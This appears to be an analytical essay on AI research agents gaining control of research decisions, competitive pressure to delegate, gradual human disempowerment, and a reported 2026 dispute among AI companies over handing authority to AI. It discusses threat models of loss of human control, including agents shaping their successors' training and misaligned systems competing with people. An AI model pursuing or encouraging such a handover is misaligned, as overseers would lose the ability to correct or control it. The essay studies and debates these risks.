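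The compiler analogy is limited because a compiler follows fixed rules, whereas a research agent has to decide what a vague instruction means. Longer tasks contain more of these decisions. Suppose a researcher chooses what to do next each time an agent finishes a task. If work that would take a human 270 hours is split into two-hour tasks, the researcher makes 135 such choices. With 27-hour tasks the researcher makes ten, and with a single 270-hour task, one. At METR's current doubling rate, the time horizon would grow from 27 to about 270 hours in a year.

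The agent makes the other 134 choices. It decides which failed experiment deserves a second try, which surprising result to ignore, and when the evidence is good enough to stop. Assigning the longer task gives the agent this authority over the direction of research, without anyone having to grant it separately. Researchers could ask agents to stop at certain kinds of decision, but each stop loses some of the time that the longer task was supposed to save.

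### Why developers may give up choices they want to keep

As agents speed up the rest of the work, human decisions take up a larger share of the total time. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take more of researchers' effort and to become the main bottlenecks.

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, with eight spent on experiments and two on deciding what to try next. The table shows how much time a company would save if AI made those decisions ten times faster.

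| Speed of experiments | Cycle with human decisions | Cycle with AI decisions | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 days | 8.2 days | 18% |
| 10 times faster | 2.8 days | 1 day | 64% |
| 100 times faster | 2.08 days | 0.28 days | 87% |

When experiments run at their original speed, a company loses little time by having people make the decisions. Once experiments run a hundred times faster, this choice gives up most of the possible speed. This assumes that AI decides as well as people do. If AI's choices lead to many more wasted experiments, the company may save no time by letting it decide.

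Competition puts pressure on companies to take the saving. Suppose two companies both prefer to keep people in charge of research decisions. For each company, getting ahead is worth 3, falling behind is worth −3, and the added risk of handing the decisions to AI is worth −2. The table shows one company's result.

| | Rival keeps its decisions | Rival hands them over |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its decisions | 0 | −3 |
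| Company hands them over | 1 | −2 |

Whatever the rival does, the company does better by handing over decisions. The rival is in the same position, so both end up at −2, although both would have preferred 0. An enforceable agreement would solve the problem, as would a rule that made each company pay for more of the harm it caused. If the cost of handing over decisions rose from 2 to 4, a company would do better by keeping them, whatever its rival did.

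Some people inside the companies say openly that they would like to go slower. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI described its faster research the same weekend its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules.

Restricting one project may also just move the effort elsewhere. In August, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model to more secure systems. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction hardly changed the total amount of training, though it could still have reduced the risk, because the other models may have been less dangerous.

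### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry from AI companies to society as a whole. It argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power, as AI replaces human labour and thought in many small steps that each make sense at the time.

The argument starts from the reasons economies, governments and cultures serve people at all. Some are explicit, such as voting and consumer choice. Others are implicit and arise because these institutions need people to run them. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and one that depends on soldiers cannot easily order them to attack their own families. If AI does the work and provides the security, the government loses these implicit reasons to serve people, even if elections continue.

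The losses can also reinforce one another. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for favourable laws. AI-made news and entertainment can change what voters want. The new laws and preferences can then speed up automation. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to an irreversible loss of human influence.

AI companies need researchers who are willing to do the work, which gives those researchers an implicit check on what the companies do. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military after thousands of its employees objected. A company whose agents did nearly all the research would have less to fear from a protest. Agents might refuse some requests too, but the company trains them and can change what they refuse.

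One objection is that the process is going more slowly than the theory suggests. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made this case in an October lecture. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that someone who learned about today's AI five or ten years ago would probably have expected much higher joblessness and much more disempowerment. Ball adapted the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which gives his own views and not necessarily OpenAI's. He says he despises the consensus of the title, which is the belief in the industry that AI will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society.

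Employment is an imperfect measure of control, though. OpenAI's researchers still have their jobs while agents work three times as many hours as they do. Kulveit and colleagues expect the implicit checks to fail only once institutions stop needing people, so they could accept that this need still exists. Ball allows that he could be wrong. He said that if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

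Another objection is that AI that faithfully served its users would warn them that they were losing influence and help them prevent it. That would help, but it may not solve the coordination problem. Even with an honest adviser that explained the situation perfectly, each of the two companies in the example could still do better by handing over its decisions. Advisers might help the companies reach an agreement, provided that each company could check whether the other was keeping to it.

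Another weakness is that the theory is hard to test before it is too late. Earlier technologies also replaced human labour, and people in many countries gained political rights as this happened. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that those machines still needed people to run them.

### Settling values without falling behind

People who want time to decide what they value face the same pressure as the two companies. One proposal from AI alignment research is to separate deliberation from competition, so that neither affects the outcome of the other. Competition pushes people to rely on whichever AI is available first and to adopt whichever ideas spread best. Deliberation is meant to let them rely on an AI only when they trust its judgement more than their own, and adopt views they really believe.

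The simplest way to separate competition from deliberation would be to pause competition until people had worked out what they wanted. That would mean halting military conflict, and also economic development that could put someone ahead, which is a lot to ask. The alternative is for AI systems to do the competing. They would earn money and protect their owners, who could take as long as they liked to decide what to do with the results. The owners would then tell the systems how to use the influence gained.

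In a selection process, this would mean letting AI search at full speed for things that are useful under almost any values, such as better security or cheaper energy, while people postponed the choices that depend on which values are right. This works only if those choices can wait. Training a model often involves such choices, because it also shapes how the model behaves and what it refuses to do.

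The proposal depends on AI that pursues its owners' interests. A misaligned system would have the opposite effect, because to keep up, people would have to give power to systems that compete with them. The proposal also depends on people being able to deliberate without interference. But people need to hear others' arguments to think well, and anyone who wants their support can use the same conversation to manipulate them.

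A deeper objection is that competition may help people deliberate well. A company or country that adopts a foolish belief often suffers for it, and others learn from the example. If AI protected everyone's wealth regardless of what they believed, a group could hold a bad idea indefinitely, or ask its AI to make the idea permanent. The disagreement over how serious this is rests largely on guesses. In one exchange about the proposal, a critic guessed that poor deliberation would lose more than half of the future's potential value, while the proposal's defender guessed about 20%. The defender favoured restricting some kinds of binding commitment, so that people could not lock in a view before they had thought it through.

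Timing is a problem even for supporters. People might need ten years or a generation to deliberate about such questions, and a tenfold annual increase in AI capability leaves little time for that. The defender's best guess was that AI systems would first have to negotiate agreements, at their own speed, to keep slower people from losing everything in the meantime. People would then depend on those agreements before they had finished deciding what they wanted from them.

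### If machines choose better

So far, the pressure to hand decisions over to AI has come from its speed. But AI might also become better than people at making those decisions, and then someone would have to explain why people should keep the final say.

Supporters of delegation often point to self-driving cars. If they cause fewer injuries than human drivers, insisting on a human driver means accepting avoidable injuries. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes how some people in the industry extend this argument to curing diseases and preventing disasters. They think that once AI is demonstrably better at these tasks, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical. A human veto can also make results worse, as it did when physicians classified heart sounds with an AI that was still reliable.

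The writer Scott Alexander goes much further. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's, and tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

The car example is persuasive because almost everyone agrees on what a better driver is, and anyone can count the injuries. AI research also has measures of progress, such as test scores, but a higher score does not show that people want the resulting AI. Anyone who says a machine chooses research directions better has to say by what criterion, and choosing the criterion is part of choosing the direction.

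Teslo's main objection is about consent. It is unclear what democracy would mean after such a transfer, at what point most of humanity would have agreed to it, or how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. These objections apply even if the AI makes no mistakes. People can object to a ruler they did not choose even if the ruler governs well, much as an adult can object to a stranger who manages their money without permission and makes a profit.

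Values also change, so handing over authority permanently is a problem even when everyone consents. Suppose the British electorate of 1850 had permanently given authority to a machine that had a perfect model of its values. Women and most men could not vote, so the machine would have served the views of a small minority. Extending the vote took decades of argument and protest by people whose values the machine would not have been instructed to serve. A more capable machine might have predicted where the argument would lead. But people could not have corrected it if its prediction was wrong, and its decisions would have influenced which arguments they heard.

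None of this is a reason to do everything by hand. Patients delegate an operation to a surgeon but can still refuse it, and shareholders delegate the running of their company to a chief executive but can still dismiss the executive. Handing over a task remains delegation as long as people set its purpose and limits, can find out what the delegate did, and can take the task back.

Taking a task back requires more than the legal right to do so. A company can order its agents to stop writing code, but if they wrote nine-tenths of it and few employees understand the result, stopping them may be too expensive. People can therefore lose control through many small delegations without ever choosing to give it up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something similar. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his prediction that in five to 20 years "all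 humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

Task and authority are hardest to separate in AI research. Unlike a self-driving car, whose driving does not change the next car, an agent that chooses its successor's training method helps determine how that successor behaves. This includes how readily the successor accepts correction and what advice it gives about delegating more.

### The dispute of November 2026

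These arguments became a public quarrel among AI companies on 25 November 2026. Mills reported in Axios, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also listed past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to people or other AI systems.

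The first remark is about what people should want, while the one about research is a forecast. Mills also noted that Amodei had spoken of many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Rival executives had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future and, according to Castro, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

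Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he believed that people should surrender free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. He said the reporting had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought letting AI do such tasks was clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives.

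He made an exception for AI research, arguing that if AI builds successive generations of leading models with too little supervision, their capabilities could advance faster than people can control or adapt to them. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

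Axios stood by its report. A spokesperson told Newsweek that the report "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

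Much of what the two sides said is compatible. Some Anthropic employees may favour a handover that their chief executive rejects, and he can support AI control of certain life-critical tasks while opposing government by AI. All the companies involved have a commercial interest in their public image, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time only a week earlier. On the research that produces the next AI, Amodei's call for meaningful supervision resembles OpenAI's stated aim of building, by March 2028, an automated researcher that works under human supervision. Neither statement specifies which research decisions people would keep, or how an outsider could check that they had kept them.
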